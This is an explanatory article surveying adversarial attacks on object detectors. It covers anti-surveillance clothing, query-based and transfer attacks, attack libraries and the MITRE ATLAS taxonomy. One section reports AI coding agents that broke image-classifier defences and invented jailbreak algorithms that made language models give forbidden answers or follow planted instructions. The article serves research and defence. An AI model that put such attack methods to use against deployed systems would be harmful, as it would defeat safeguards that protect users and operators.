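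Swearingen says he has beaten every model he has tested, but not with a single pattern. He told Fast Company Middle East that he is now looking for one pattern that defeats many models. That would be a much stronger result than beating each model with some pattern. Even random noise made YOLOv2 miss 13% of people in the earlier experiment, so someone who tries millions of patterns will find many that work on a few images by luck. A wearer also usually doesn't know which detector a camera runs, so they can't choose the right shirt for it.

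The clothes include a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, each in an edition of 50, with a pattern generated for each buyer. Most patterns are repeating tiles. The Yaris result may not apply to the clothes, because a car is rigid and has a much larger printed area, whereas a sweatshirt creases and leaves the head and legs uncovered. Swearingen also told Wilmore that he wants a scarf that nobody sitting next to the wearer would recognise as anti-surveillance clothing. Its pattern would have to look natural as well as work on many detection models.

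### The Weckert shirt

A video by the artist Simon Weckert shows a detector marking every passer-by as "person" except the one wearing his anti-surveillance shirt. Weckert says that the detector in his demonstrations is a generic open-source YOLO and that he makes no claim about any government system, because outsiders cannot test them. He trained the pattern with the public code of Hu and colleagues, so it derives from the all-over textures described above.

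The passers-by are a simple control, since they show the detector was working at the time. But they wear different clothes and walk in different places, and a success rate can't be calculated from a selected clip. Filming the same person on the same route in a plain shirt would be a better comparison.

Weckert told Dezeen (*Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*) that the saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers, while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. This is plausible, but he could test it by printing the same shapes in dull colours, or the same colours in another arrangement, and counting the detections. Anyone who buys the shirt can run that kind of test at home with YOLO, but not on a railway station's camera, because they can't see whether it detected them.

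## What must the attacker know or be able to reach?

An attacker can sometimes fool a vision detector without having its weights or testing images on it, but the attack is much more likely to work with that access. With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients on the target itself. With query-based access, they submit images to the target and learn from the boxes it returns. With no-box access, they can do neither before the attack, so they have to prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model, or without any detector, and can't test whether it works on the target.

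Papers often use "black-box" for both query-based and no-box access, although the two differ greatly. An attacker with query access can check whether an image works before using it, while one with no-box access finds out only during the attack. "Grey-box" usually means partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights.

### Knowledge, queries and input

These terms don't describe what the attacker can change in the detector's input. Knowing the model, querying it and changing its input are separate abilities, and attackers in different positions have different combinations of them.

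| Attacker | Has the weights | Can query the deployed system | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uploading photos to a site that scans for banned goods | no | yes, by seeing which photos it accepts | every pixel |
| A passer-by whose shirt carries a pattern, near a camera with an unknown detector | no | no | their own clothes |
| The same passer-by, if the camera runs a public YOLO model | yes | no, but can test a copy at home | their own clothes |
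| An intruder on that camera's video link | yes | only if they can see the output | every pixel |
| The owner of a car that displays the signs it detects | no | yes, slowly | objects in the scene |

The weights are valuable because they let an attacker compute gradients. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, TOG's untargeted attack used ten gradient steps and a budget of 10/255, and lowered mAP by 56% on Faster R-CNN and 60% on YOLOv3. Knowing only the architecture, for example that a camera runs YOLOv3, is much less useful than having the camera's own version of the model. Winter and colleagues took images that TOG had perturbed for its own YOLOv3 and ran them on the YOLOv3 from another software library. mAP was 1.88% on TOG's model and 59.47% on the other, although both scored between 75% and 79% on clean images.

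Query access doesn't require any knowledge of the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave. The attacker can query it without limit but can't read its weights. An online service, by contrast, may charge for each query or limit how many a user can send.

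Targets also differ in how much detail their output gives the attacker. Suya and colleagues distinguish classifiers that return only a label, those that return scores for the few most likely classes, and those that return a score for every class. A detector usually returns its final boxes, each with one label and one score.

### Using answers in place of gradients

An attacker can estimate a gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, submitting the image and seeing how much the loss changes. A full estimate takes one query per value, or 34 hours for a 640 by 640 pixel colour image at ten queries per second. PGD needs a new estimate at every step. Some later methods change many pixels at random in each query, which gives a rougher estimate much sooner. Others search for a good perturbation without estimating the gradient. Suya and colleagues say that searching without gradients tends to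 work better for attacks with a fixed budget, especially in the L∞ norm.

This search is harder on a detector than on a classifier because the attacker can't see the duplicate boxes that NMS removes. If the attacker lowers the visible box's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector may next return a previously hidden duplicate that scores 0.8, so the attacker sees a drop of only 0.1.

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses random search to attack detectors that return only final boxes and top scores. In each round, the attack picks rectangles on or near the objects and changes their pixels by the maximum amount, flipping some changes from brighter to darker. It submits the image, computes a loss from the returned boxes and keeps the changes if the loss has fallen. For a box above a set score, the loss is its overlap with the real object, so the search tries to push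 the box away. For a box below that score, the loss is based on the score itself. Changing a whole rectangle at once is meant to suppress the detector's hidden candidate boxes along with the visible one.

To save further queries, the attack searches only the outlines and key points of objects, where white-box perturbations tend to concentrate. It also changes many rectangles per query at first, reducing the number to one by the end. In the group's analysis, the main error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(QP) for Q queries and P rectangles per query, so changing four rectangles at a time instead of one would halve it. The analysis assumes that the detector's output changes smoothly, but final boxes appear and disappear abruptly, so the formula is a reason to expect a speed-up but doesn't guarantee one.

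The rectangle attack worked on Faster R-CNN, YOLO, FCOS and ATSS. Liang and colleagues call it the first query-based attack on object detection, but Winter and colleagues describe an earlier one, Evaporate Attack (2020), which combines two other gradient-free search methods. The rectangle attack doesn't always rely on queries alone, because it can find the important areas with another detector that the attacker owns instead of from the returned boxes.

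Conventional query attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries per image, and Nguyen and colleagues found that several papers allowed between 5,000 and 100,000. At ten queries per second, 100,000 queries take almost three hours, and that many similar images could make the operator suspicious. Published query counts can be misleading, because Nguyen's group also use "query" for each step of a white-box attack. An attacker can take those steps on their own copy of the model, for free and without anyone else seeing them.

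### Several surrogates and five queries

An attacker who owns a few detectors can do most of the work on them and save the queries for final adjustments. EBAD, the mislabelling attack mentioned earlier, works this way. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, compute one perturbation on several surrogates at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

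α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

Equal weights work badly, because detectors compute their losses differently. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so the optimisation mostly fooled YOLOv3. The attack succeeded on YOLOv3 in 91.5% of images but on Faster R-CNN in only 27.9%. To correct this, the group set each weight to

αᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61 / (2 × 60) = 0.51 and 61 / (2 × 1) = 30.5. Each weighted loss is then 30.5, so the two models count equally at the start.

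The attack uses queries to adjust these weights to the target. It computes a perturbation and tests it. If the perturbation fails, the attack raises or lowers one weight by a fixed step, tests the new perturbation that results, and keeps whichever weight gave the lower loss on the target. It then moves on to the next weight. Even a few queries can help because the attack adjusts only a handful of weights instead of a million pixels.

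Cai and colleagues tested this on 500 VOC images with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 10/255. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the chosen wrong class at the object's location with an IoU above 0.3, a looser threshold than the usual 0.5. The last column gives the results for CAA, which also relabels nearby objects to keep the scene plausible.

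| Target | Equal weights, no queries | Balanced weights, no queries | Balanced weights, 5 queries | CAA, 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 11.6% | 30.9% | 53.2% | 22.6% |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2% | 33.4% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| FoveaBox | 9.0% | 27.2% | 47.2% | 33.6% |
| FreeAnchor | 13.4% | 36.0% | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| DETR | 5.6% | 12.2% | 29.0% | 20.2% |

Balancing the weights at least doubled the success rate on every target and required no access to the target. The queries then raised the success rate by another 17 to 23 points. Part of that second gain may come from having five attempts, since five different perturbations give an attacker more chances than one, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

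EBAD needs few queries, but Winter and colleagues classify it as grey-box because it uses the target's loss, which an ordinary service doesn't return. The rectangle attack needs many more queries but uses only the final boxes and their scores. To use EBAD against a service that returns only boxes, an attacker would have to replace the loss with something they could calculate from the boxes, and the success rates in the table might not hold.

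### Attacks without any queries

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can know or use in a no-box attack. Under the strict definition in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020), the attacker has no information about the model, can't query it, can't use its training data and can collect only a few dozen images of their own. That is too few to train a good classifier, so Li, Guo and Chen trained auto-encoders, which learn to reconstruct images, and used them to compute perturbations. These lowered the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.40% and were about as effective as perturbations computed on a face-recognition model already trained by someone else.

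Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, also rule out training a surrogate. They say an earlier method is no-box only in a "loose sense". Their training-free perturbations fooled ten well-known image classifiers 98.13% of the time on average. Neither study tested detectors.

In the looser and more common sense, the attacker can't inspect or query the target but may use any public model as a surrogate. This is the realistic case for most people, because anyone can download a well-trained detector. The stickers that mostly failed on four commercial cars were this kind of attack.

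*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes a method that tries to make up for the missing feedback by planning the attack in advance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it estimates how likely each change of label is to succeed, then chooses the objects and wrong labels with the best chance. The new labels also have to fit together, because some defences flag unlikely combinations of objects. For example, they might flag a boat next to a car on a motorway, but not a lorry.

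The paper's results for a competing attack that does use queries show how much feedback helps. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, that attack succeeded on three black-box detectors 10.8% to 16.6% of the time without queries and 28.0% to 34.8% of the time after five queries. Raising the budget to 50/255 without queries had about the same effect, with success rates of 28.2% to 36.0%. Without queries, raising the budget above 30/255 brought almost no further gain.

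*SSMI* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) doesn't use a detector, even as a surrogate. It first finds the object's outline with a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, and replaces some of the object's pixels with nearby background. It then adjusts a blank image until the attacker's own image classifier confidently assigns it a class, though a person may see nothing recognisable in it. Finally, it copies thin strips of this image onto the object.

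The attack lowered mAP by up to 36% across four detectors, including the transformer-based Deformable DETR. The title describes making objects disappear, but the attack also created new detections. On Faster R-CNN, 55,188 of 155,714 detections disappeared and 45,901 new ones appeared, so the total fell by only 6%. Deformable DETR output exactly 500,000 boxes with and without the attack, which suggests that the group counted a fixed number of boxes per image, including many that a deployed system would discard for low confidence.

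Xia and colleagues also didn't test replacing the pixels with background without adding the strips. Covering part of an object makes it harder to detect even without an optimised pattern, as the random patch in the experiment on hiding people showed. It is therefore unclear how much the strips contribute.

### How well do perturbations transfer?

Nguyen and colleagues ran the widest comparison of single surrogates. They used each of seven detectors to attack all seven, so 42 of the 49 pairs test transfer to a different detector. They ran EBAD with one surrogate at a time and a budget of 10/255 on 500 COCO images. The table gives the relative fall in mAP. Its last column comes from a separate test that added random noise of the same maximum size to all 5,000 validation images, so comparison with the other columns is approximate.

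| Target | Attacked through itself | Average over the six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44% | 9.96% | 5.85% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 22.83% | 5.10% | 2.84% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 43.38% | 4.41% | 2.41% |
| RetinaNet | 27.40% | 11.10% | 5.78% |
| FCOS | 18.27% | 6.62% | 4.41% |
| DETR | 8.01% | 7.85% | 5.54% |
| GLIP | 14.85% | 4.58% | 3.26% |

Transfer from a single surrogate was weak. Random noise alone caused between half and three-quarters of the average fall in mAP, so the optimised part of the perturbation added only about 1 to 5 percentage points. But these figures understate EBAD's success, because it tries to mislabel one chosen object and mAP covers every object in the image.

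Similar models were not reliably good surrogates for each other. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet share a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, and perturbations made on Faster R-CNN lowered RetinaNet's mAP by 19.05%, the best transfer result. But FCOS and DETR also have that backbone, and no surrogate lowered the mAP of either by as much as 10%. Perturbations made on either of the two versions of YOLOv3, which have different backbones, lowered the other's mAP by only 6% to 8%.

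Using several surrogates helped more. Nguyen's group next made perturbations on sets of surrogates and tested them on other detectors. The group gives the number of detectors as 26, but its results table lists 23. DETR's mAP fell by 16.61% with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and by 25.47% when FCOS and SSD were added. A perturbation that fools four different designs presumably depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

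The falls were smaller for newer detectors. With four surrogates, they were 9.80% to 12.26% for versions of RTMDet, 6.33% to 13.57% for GLIP, and 6.06% and 9.14% for the two versions of Grounding DINO. GLIP and Grounding DINO are vision-language models, which learn from text as well as images. The survey's figure of below 10% for all three families applies only to the attack with two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

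Detection accuracy fell most for small objects. For the larger version of Grounding DINO, the four-surrogate attack lowered average precision by 14.19% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and by 3.46% on large ones. A distant pedestrian may therefore be easier to hide than one would expect from the overall figures. The researchers didn't break down the noise results by size, so part of this difference may arise because small objects are more sensitive to any disturbance.

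### Robust detectors or outdated attacks?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their benchmark includes four detectors that they never used as surrogates. The table gives the relative drop in mAP for each, with ε set to 30 for CAA and EBAD. OSFD, which distorts a network's internal features, appears three times because they computed it on three surrogates.

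| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

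These results support the narrower conclusion that the attacks transfer poorly to DINO. DETR is also a transformer-based detector, but it lost about 90% of its mAP under OSFD, and it lost more than FCOS did under CAA and EBAD. YOLOX is convolutional, yet CAA and EBAD barely affected it. The detectors that resisted those two attacks were the newer and more accurate ones, whatever their architecture.

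DINO may have done well because it is hard to fool, or because nobody had designed a perturbation for a model like it. Winter and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since the attacks' public code relies on older software that doesn't include the newest detectors.

There is good evidence that the choice of surrogate matters. DINO's Swin backbone is a transformer, as is the backbone of the benchmark's Mask R-CNN. OSFD lowered DINO's mAP by 40.2% when computed on Mask R-CNN and by 15.4% when computed on Faster R-CNN. Nguyen's group found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP, a vision-language model, in a pair of surrogates increased the drop for the smaller Grounding DINO, also a vision-language model, from 5.82% to 7.95%. The drop shrank slightly for all four versions of RTMDet, which is convolutional.

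A low transfer score also doesn't mean that a model would resist a direct attack. GLIP lost an average of 4.58% of its mAP when attacks were built on other surrogates, but 14.85% when the attack was built on GLIP itself, close to the 17.44% for Faster R-CNN. DETR's mAP fell by only 8.01% under EBAD's direct attack, but AFOG, the attack on transformer-based detectors described earlier, removed most of it, though with a larger budget of 30/255 and only at the image size used in the attack. The small drop under EBAD therefore reflects the weakness of that attack more than the robustness of DETR.

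But unsuitable surrogates probably don't fully explain DINO's results. The OSFD perturbations from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN lowered DETR's mAP by 89.8%, even though DETR has an unrelated backbone. DINO kept about 60% of its score, so it may have some real robustness, perhaps from its size or training. A direct attack on DINO using its own gradients would help settle the question, but neither benchmark includes one. If DINO's mAP collapsed under that attack, attackers would mainly need better surrogates, and DINO's published weights could provide one.

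### How assumed access changes the ranking

Two attacks are comparable only if the attacker starts with the same resources in both. Suya and colleagues found that papers on image classifiers often compare a new attack with older ones in which the attacker has less access. In one case, a paper's claim that its new attack was better no longer held once they gave the older query-based attack surrogate models too.

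The EBAD results show how easily this can happen with detectors. When both attacks have five queries, EBAD beats CAA on all five targets. When CAA has five queries and EBAD has none, CAA wins on FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR, and EBAD wins on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN. A paper that made only the second comparison could present CAA as the better attack on most targets.

Winter and colleagues removed the queries to the final target from both CAA and EBAD. They say that CAA is stronger on its own surrogates and EBAD transfers better. Their results at ε = 30 clearly support the first claim, with a fall of 95.7% for CAA on Faster R-CNN against 67.1% for EBAD. But the two attacks performed about equally on unfamiliar detectors, with CAA slightly ahead on FCOS and DETR, and EBAD ahead by at most 1.5 points on YOLOX and DINO.

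More access doesn't always produce a better attack in practice. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to classifiers that return scores for only the few likeliest classes, and beat every earlier attack for that setting. Their attacks did worse than the best ones that use only the label, even though an attacker who has the scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack. This is because researchers have put more work into the label-only setting. A low success rate for a given level of access therefore doesn't show that the target is safe, since few people may have tried attacking with that access.

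The time allowed also affects how attacks rank. Papers usually give each attack the same number of optimisation steps, but steps can take very different amounts of time. Suya and colleagues found that some transfer attacks reached much higher success rates when attacks were given equal time instead of equal steps. In the time CAA needs for one image in the detector benchmark, an attacker could run EBAD almost five times with different settings. If they could also query the target, they could keep whichever result worked.

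## Where do attack tools come from, and does it matter?

An attacker can download a tool, adapt someone else's, write a new one or buy a finished product such as a patterned shirt. The tool's origin affects how much work the attack takes and whether researchers have been able to test it, but it doesn't reliably show how skilled the attacker is or how dangerous the attack is.

### Obtaining a tool or developing one

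The usual reference for this distinction is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American research organisation MITRE. It has one category for obtaining existing attack code and another for developing new attacks. The entry on obtaining code lists three open libraries: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Researchers use them for experiments, but attackers can too. The entry on developing attacks covers people who build on a library, implement an idea from a published paper or design an attack for one particular model. MITRE expects attackers to look for existing code and to develop their own "if necessary".

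The two categories overlap, because attackers may modify the code they obtain or start from a library when they develop an attack. Someone who changes ten lines of ART to suit a particular camera fits both. ATLAS has a separate entry for physical countermeasures, such as printed stickers and T-shirts, which an attacker may acquire or make. The table divides these possibilities more finely.

| Tool | ATLAS category | Example | Work left for the attacker |
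|---|---|---|---|
| Library used as it is | obtain | DPatch in ART | choosing settings |
| Code published with a paper | obtain | the code behind Weckert's shirt | getting the code to run, training a pattern |
| Modified code | obtain or develop | a library attack adapted to another detector | programming and testing |
| New method | develop | noRecognition, which has published little about how its patterns work | research, programming and testing |
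| Finished product | acquire a physical countermeasure | a shirt bought from an artist | wearing it |

These labels describe how the attacker came to have the tool. Hu and colleagues developed the method behind AdvTexture, Weckert obtained their code, and anyone who buys his shirt acquires a finished product. The camera records the same kind of pattern in every case, so an analyst who has only the footage usually can't tell where the tool came from.

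### What the libraries contain

ART is an open-source Python library of published attacks that people can run on their own models. It includes DPatch, the early patch attack on detectors described above, and Nguyen and colleagues used ART's version in their comparison.

HEART, a hardened extension of ART, adapts ART's attacks for testing and evaluating models. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, a beginner's guide, attacks a classifier of drone images rather than a detector. Adding simulated laser beams lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 50%, though on only ten images. HopSkipJump, a query-based attack also used in the guide, returned several images unchanged because it had not found an adversarial version to start from. An attacker who uses a library therefore doesn't have to program the attack, but still has to find settings that work.

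Most attacks on detectors are available only as research code, if at all. Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks and mark 12 as having public code, including DPatch, TOG, Daedalus, EBAD and the rectangle attack. They list no public code for the universal attack U-DOS, the query-based Evaporate Attack or the zero-query attack that plans its label changes in advance. Anyone who wants to use an attack without public code has to rebuild it from the paper. The true number may be higher than 12, because the list also leaves Phantom Sponges unmarked, although Winter and colleagues included it in their benchmark.

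Public code may also cover only one version of a method. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) describes the sticker attack RP₂ as available on GitHub, but the team that tested stickers on commercial cars found no public code for it. Both may be right, since Yamaguchi and Aoki analysed image classifiers and the car team needed an attack on detectors.

### How public code shapes the evidence

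Nguyen and colleagues set out to evaluate the 12 attacks with public code but could compare only five. They left out others because the code was outdated or lacked instructions, and asking the developers for help didn't work. They took DPatch from ART and rewrote TOG to move it from the TensorFlow framework to PyTorch. Their ranking therefore covers only the attacks they could run, and may omit the strongest attack on detectors.

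A rewritten attack can also perform very differently from the original. Chow's group reported that TOG's vanishing attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO images from 54.89% to 0.51%. The version by Nguyen's group lowered it only from 52.80% to 32.10%, despite a slightly larger perturbation budget (10/255 instead of about 8/255). The rewriting may not be the cause, because the two groups used different trained weights and may have used different settings. But someone who read only the later comparison would think TOG much weaker than Chow's group reported.

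Using the same rules for every attack doesn't fully solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack ten steps, while DPatch normally takes between 1,000 and 20,000. DPatch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 6.37%, compared with 19.96% for DPAttack, another patch attack. An attacker who has time to optimise a patch in advance needs to know which one does more damage after thousands of steps, and this test doesn't measure that.

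Code is often missing or broken in research on adversarial attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that only half had released code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers that proposed defences for image classifiers and had public code. They spent up to a few hours on each and could run the code for only 46 (22%). Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing documentation.

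### Does a custom tool mean a more dangerous attacker?

Risk analysts sometimes treat an easily available attack as a more likely one. Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate the probability of an attack method as

probability = error rate × frequency

The error rate is how often the method fools the model in experiments. The frequency is a number from 0 to 1 for how easy the method is to use. They argue that the fast gradient sign method should get a higher frequency than RP₂, because libraries such as ART include it, while an attacker would have to build a working program from RP₂'s experimental code. Suppose a library attack has an error rate of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.8, and an attack available only as research code has an error rate of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.2. The library attack scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the stronger attack scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

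This calculation relies on frequencies that nobody has measured. Yamaguchi and Aoki point out that ATLAS doesn't identify the methods attackers use, so the analyst has to guess.

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity level for each technique, which grades the evidence that attackers use it. The lowest level, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked only in research. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists obtaining existing attack code as "realized", which means that someone has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attacks* lists developing one's own attacks at a lower level, "demonstrated". This fits the idea that attackers prefer ready-made tools, but the levels don't show that anyone has used ART against a camera, because ATLAS covers all kinds of AI systems, including malware filters and chatbots.

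Real attackers may not need either kind of tool. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. In their phishing study, described earlier, attackers relied on simple image edits. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

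Cost may explain this. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than optimising an adversarial example. A criminal who can evade detection by blurring a logo has no reason to pay for such a tool.

Apruzzese's group acknowledges that the evidence can't rule out gradient-based attacks. The phishing samples came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would not include an attack that made it confidently wrong. An intrusion that a camera misses may also go unreported. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* made the same claim about network intrusion, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds no independent evidence.

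Attackers can also optimise without gradients, using test results to guide their search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them and keeps the best. The query-based attacks on vision detectors described earlier work in much the same way.

The ATLAS case studies of vision systems mostly involve faces and simple methods. MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them, used a physical countermeasure to fool a commercial face identification service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the team combined this with ordinary hacking, such as finding valid accounts. ATLAS labels the case an exercise, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not whether criminals use it.

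An early *Case Studies Page* from MITRE also lists a camera hijack against a facial recognition system. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports a newer case from the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, in which the attacker uses software to replace a phone's live camera feed. This is the same shortcut as replaying footage of an empty corridor, and it can be a serious threat even though the attacker may need no adversarial perturbation.

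### When an AI agent writes the attack

Writing a custom attack used to require someone who understood both the model and the defence. Language-model agents may remove that requirement, because they can write code, run it and revise it after seeing the result.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether such agents could break defences that protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to perturb the images within a fixed limit, 8/255 for colour photographs. The attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences from research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as simple exercises for a course.

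An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 exercises and 11 research defences. General-purpose coding agents, which lacked the step-by-step structure that Carlini's group built for this task, broke none.

The agent had to complete four steps, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck on research code.

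| Step | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients are available | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend this to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

It couldn't get the code for 20 defences to work in the required form, so it never got as far as attacking them. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Old code had held back Nguyen's group in much the same way.

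However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only $0.51 per defence on average, so its six successes on research code cost about $4.30 each, counting the failed attempts. At that price, an attacker could afford a tool that usually fails. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

A later study, *Claudini* (2026), suggests that agents can also improve on published methods. Researchers gave agents a library of existing attacks on language models, the results of those attacks and a script that scored new ones using a fixed amount of computing. The agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised methods. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones at getting language models to produce forbidden answers or follow instructions planted by an attacker. Algorithms they found on three smaller models also worked against a separate 70-billion-parameter model. All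 the attacks were white-box, so the attacker still needed each target's weights.

In ATLAS's terms, these agents obtained a library and developed new attacks from it in a single process. A custom attack may therefore show only that someone had access to a capable agent and a way to score its attempts.

Neither study tested vision detectors or printed patches, where attacks are harder to score. An agent could count a public YOLO model's detections after every change, but it couldn't do this for a commercial camera it can't query. Someone would also have to print and film each promising pattern, which takes far longer than running a script.

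## How do the four questions combine, and where do the categories fail?

Three effects, three forms of perturbation, three levels of access and two tool origins (obtained or developed) give 54 combinations. Tool origin doubles the number from 27 without adding a new kind of attack. TOG was a developed tool in 2020 and is an obtained tool for anyone who downloads its code today, but the perturbation and its effect are the same.

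In a good classification, the categories are exclusive (an attack fits only one category per question), exhaustive (every attack fits somewhere) and independent (the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to another), and two people classify the same attack the same way. This classification doesn't fully meet any of these four criteria, as a few real attacks show.

### Six attacks in the grid

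The table puts each attack in the closest category, even where the fit is poor.

| Attack | Effect | Perturbation | Access | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG vanishing | missed objects | new for each image | white-box | developed, code now public |
| Creation stickers (2018) | false objects | physical patch | white-box | developed |
| Phantom Sponges | slowdown | universal mask | white-box | developed, code now public |
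| Translucent patch | missed objects | physical patch | white-box, if the camera runs the model used in the design | developed |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack | missed objects | new for each image | query-based | developed, code now public |
| noRecognition | missed objects | physical patch | white-box in digital tests, no-box against the Flock camera | developed, sold as clothing |

TOG is white-box when the attacker computes the perturbation on the target itself. But Chow and colleagues also suggest using its universal version against other detectors, and an attacker who does so without querying them has no-box access. Access therefore depends on the target as well as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues instead add a grey-box or black-box label to a white-box attack if its paper shows good transfer. They give TOG all three labels, which mix what the attacker knew with how well the attack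 worked.

The creation stickers fit the grid best. The only difficulty is that each sticker is both physical and reusable, because it has to work in many video frames.

Phantom Sponges creates phantom objects to slow the detector down. The table classifies it by that aim, as Shapira and colleagues do. They contrast it with Daedalus, which also floods non-maximum suppression (NMS) with boxes but is meant to make the output wrong rather than delay it.

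*The Translucent Patch* describes a pattern on the camera lens that makes a detector miss stop signs. Its subtitle calls the attack both physical and universal. The table lists it as physical because the attacker needs physical access to the camera, and that requirement matters more in practice than whether the pattern stays the same from frame to frame.

The effect of the rectangle attack is unclear, but missed objects are the closest match because its loss pushes boxes away from real objects or lowers their scores. Nguyen's group and Winter and colleagues instead classify it as "random output", meaning the attacker wants errors of any kind. Both groups also call the rectangles patches, but "physical patch" would be wrong because the rectangles are digital changes made for one image.

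noRecognition is hard to classify by attacker access. TechSpot reports that all 11 detection models Swearingen tested are open-source and that some are in systems associated with Flock, Axon and Clearview AI. If the Flock camera ran one of these models unchanged, the car wrap would be a white-box attack, but outsiders can't check this. The wrap also fits the "patch" category poorly because it covered even the side windows, according to Carscoops (2026).

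### Where published attacks cluster

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists 23 attacks. Eleven can hide objects, three can create false ones (two can do both), and one slows the detector. The other ten only mislabel objects or cause random errors. The table below gives examples for each combination of effect and perturbation.

| Effect | New for each image | Universal mask | Physical patch |
|---|---|---|---|
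| Missed objects | many, with all three levels of access | several, such as TOG and U-DOS | many, such as the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues |
| False objects | several, such as TOG and Daedalus | few, such as the masks that resemble a bird or a cat | few, such as the creation stickers and the company logos |
| Slowdown | several, such as Overload | several, such as Phantom Sponges and TrackFlood | very few; SlowPerception uses a projector |

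White-box attacks that hide objects are the best studied, whether they use digital noise or a printed patch. Attacks that create false objects or slow the detector without using the target's weights are much rarer. The survey classifies seven attacks as purely black-box, and none of them is designed for either effect.

A combination that few papers have studied may still be practical. An attacker who can query a detector can count the boxes it returns or time its response, and either measurement could guide a search for images that slow it down. Vassilev and colleagues say that attacks on energy use and speed need only black-box access and have worked on many vision and language tasks. Researchers who study slowing detectors have probably favoured white-box access because gradients make the search easier.

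Some apparent gaps also come from the choice of papers. The survey concentrates on digital attacks and lists only three physical ones, while the simulator benchmark described earlier tested 23. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) presents universal perturbations that don't require white-box access, a combination that might otherwise look like another gap.

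### One attack in several categories

An attack can have more than one effect. At its strongest setting, Phantom Sponges caused all three with a single mask, since it also made YOLOv5 miss most of the real objects.

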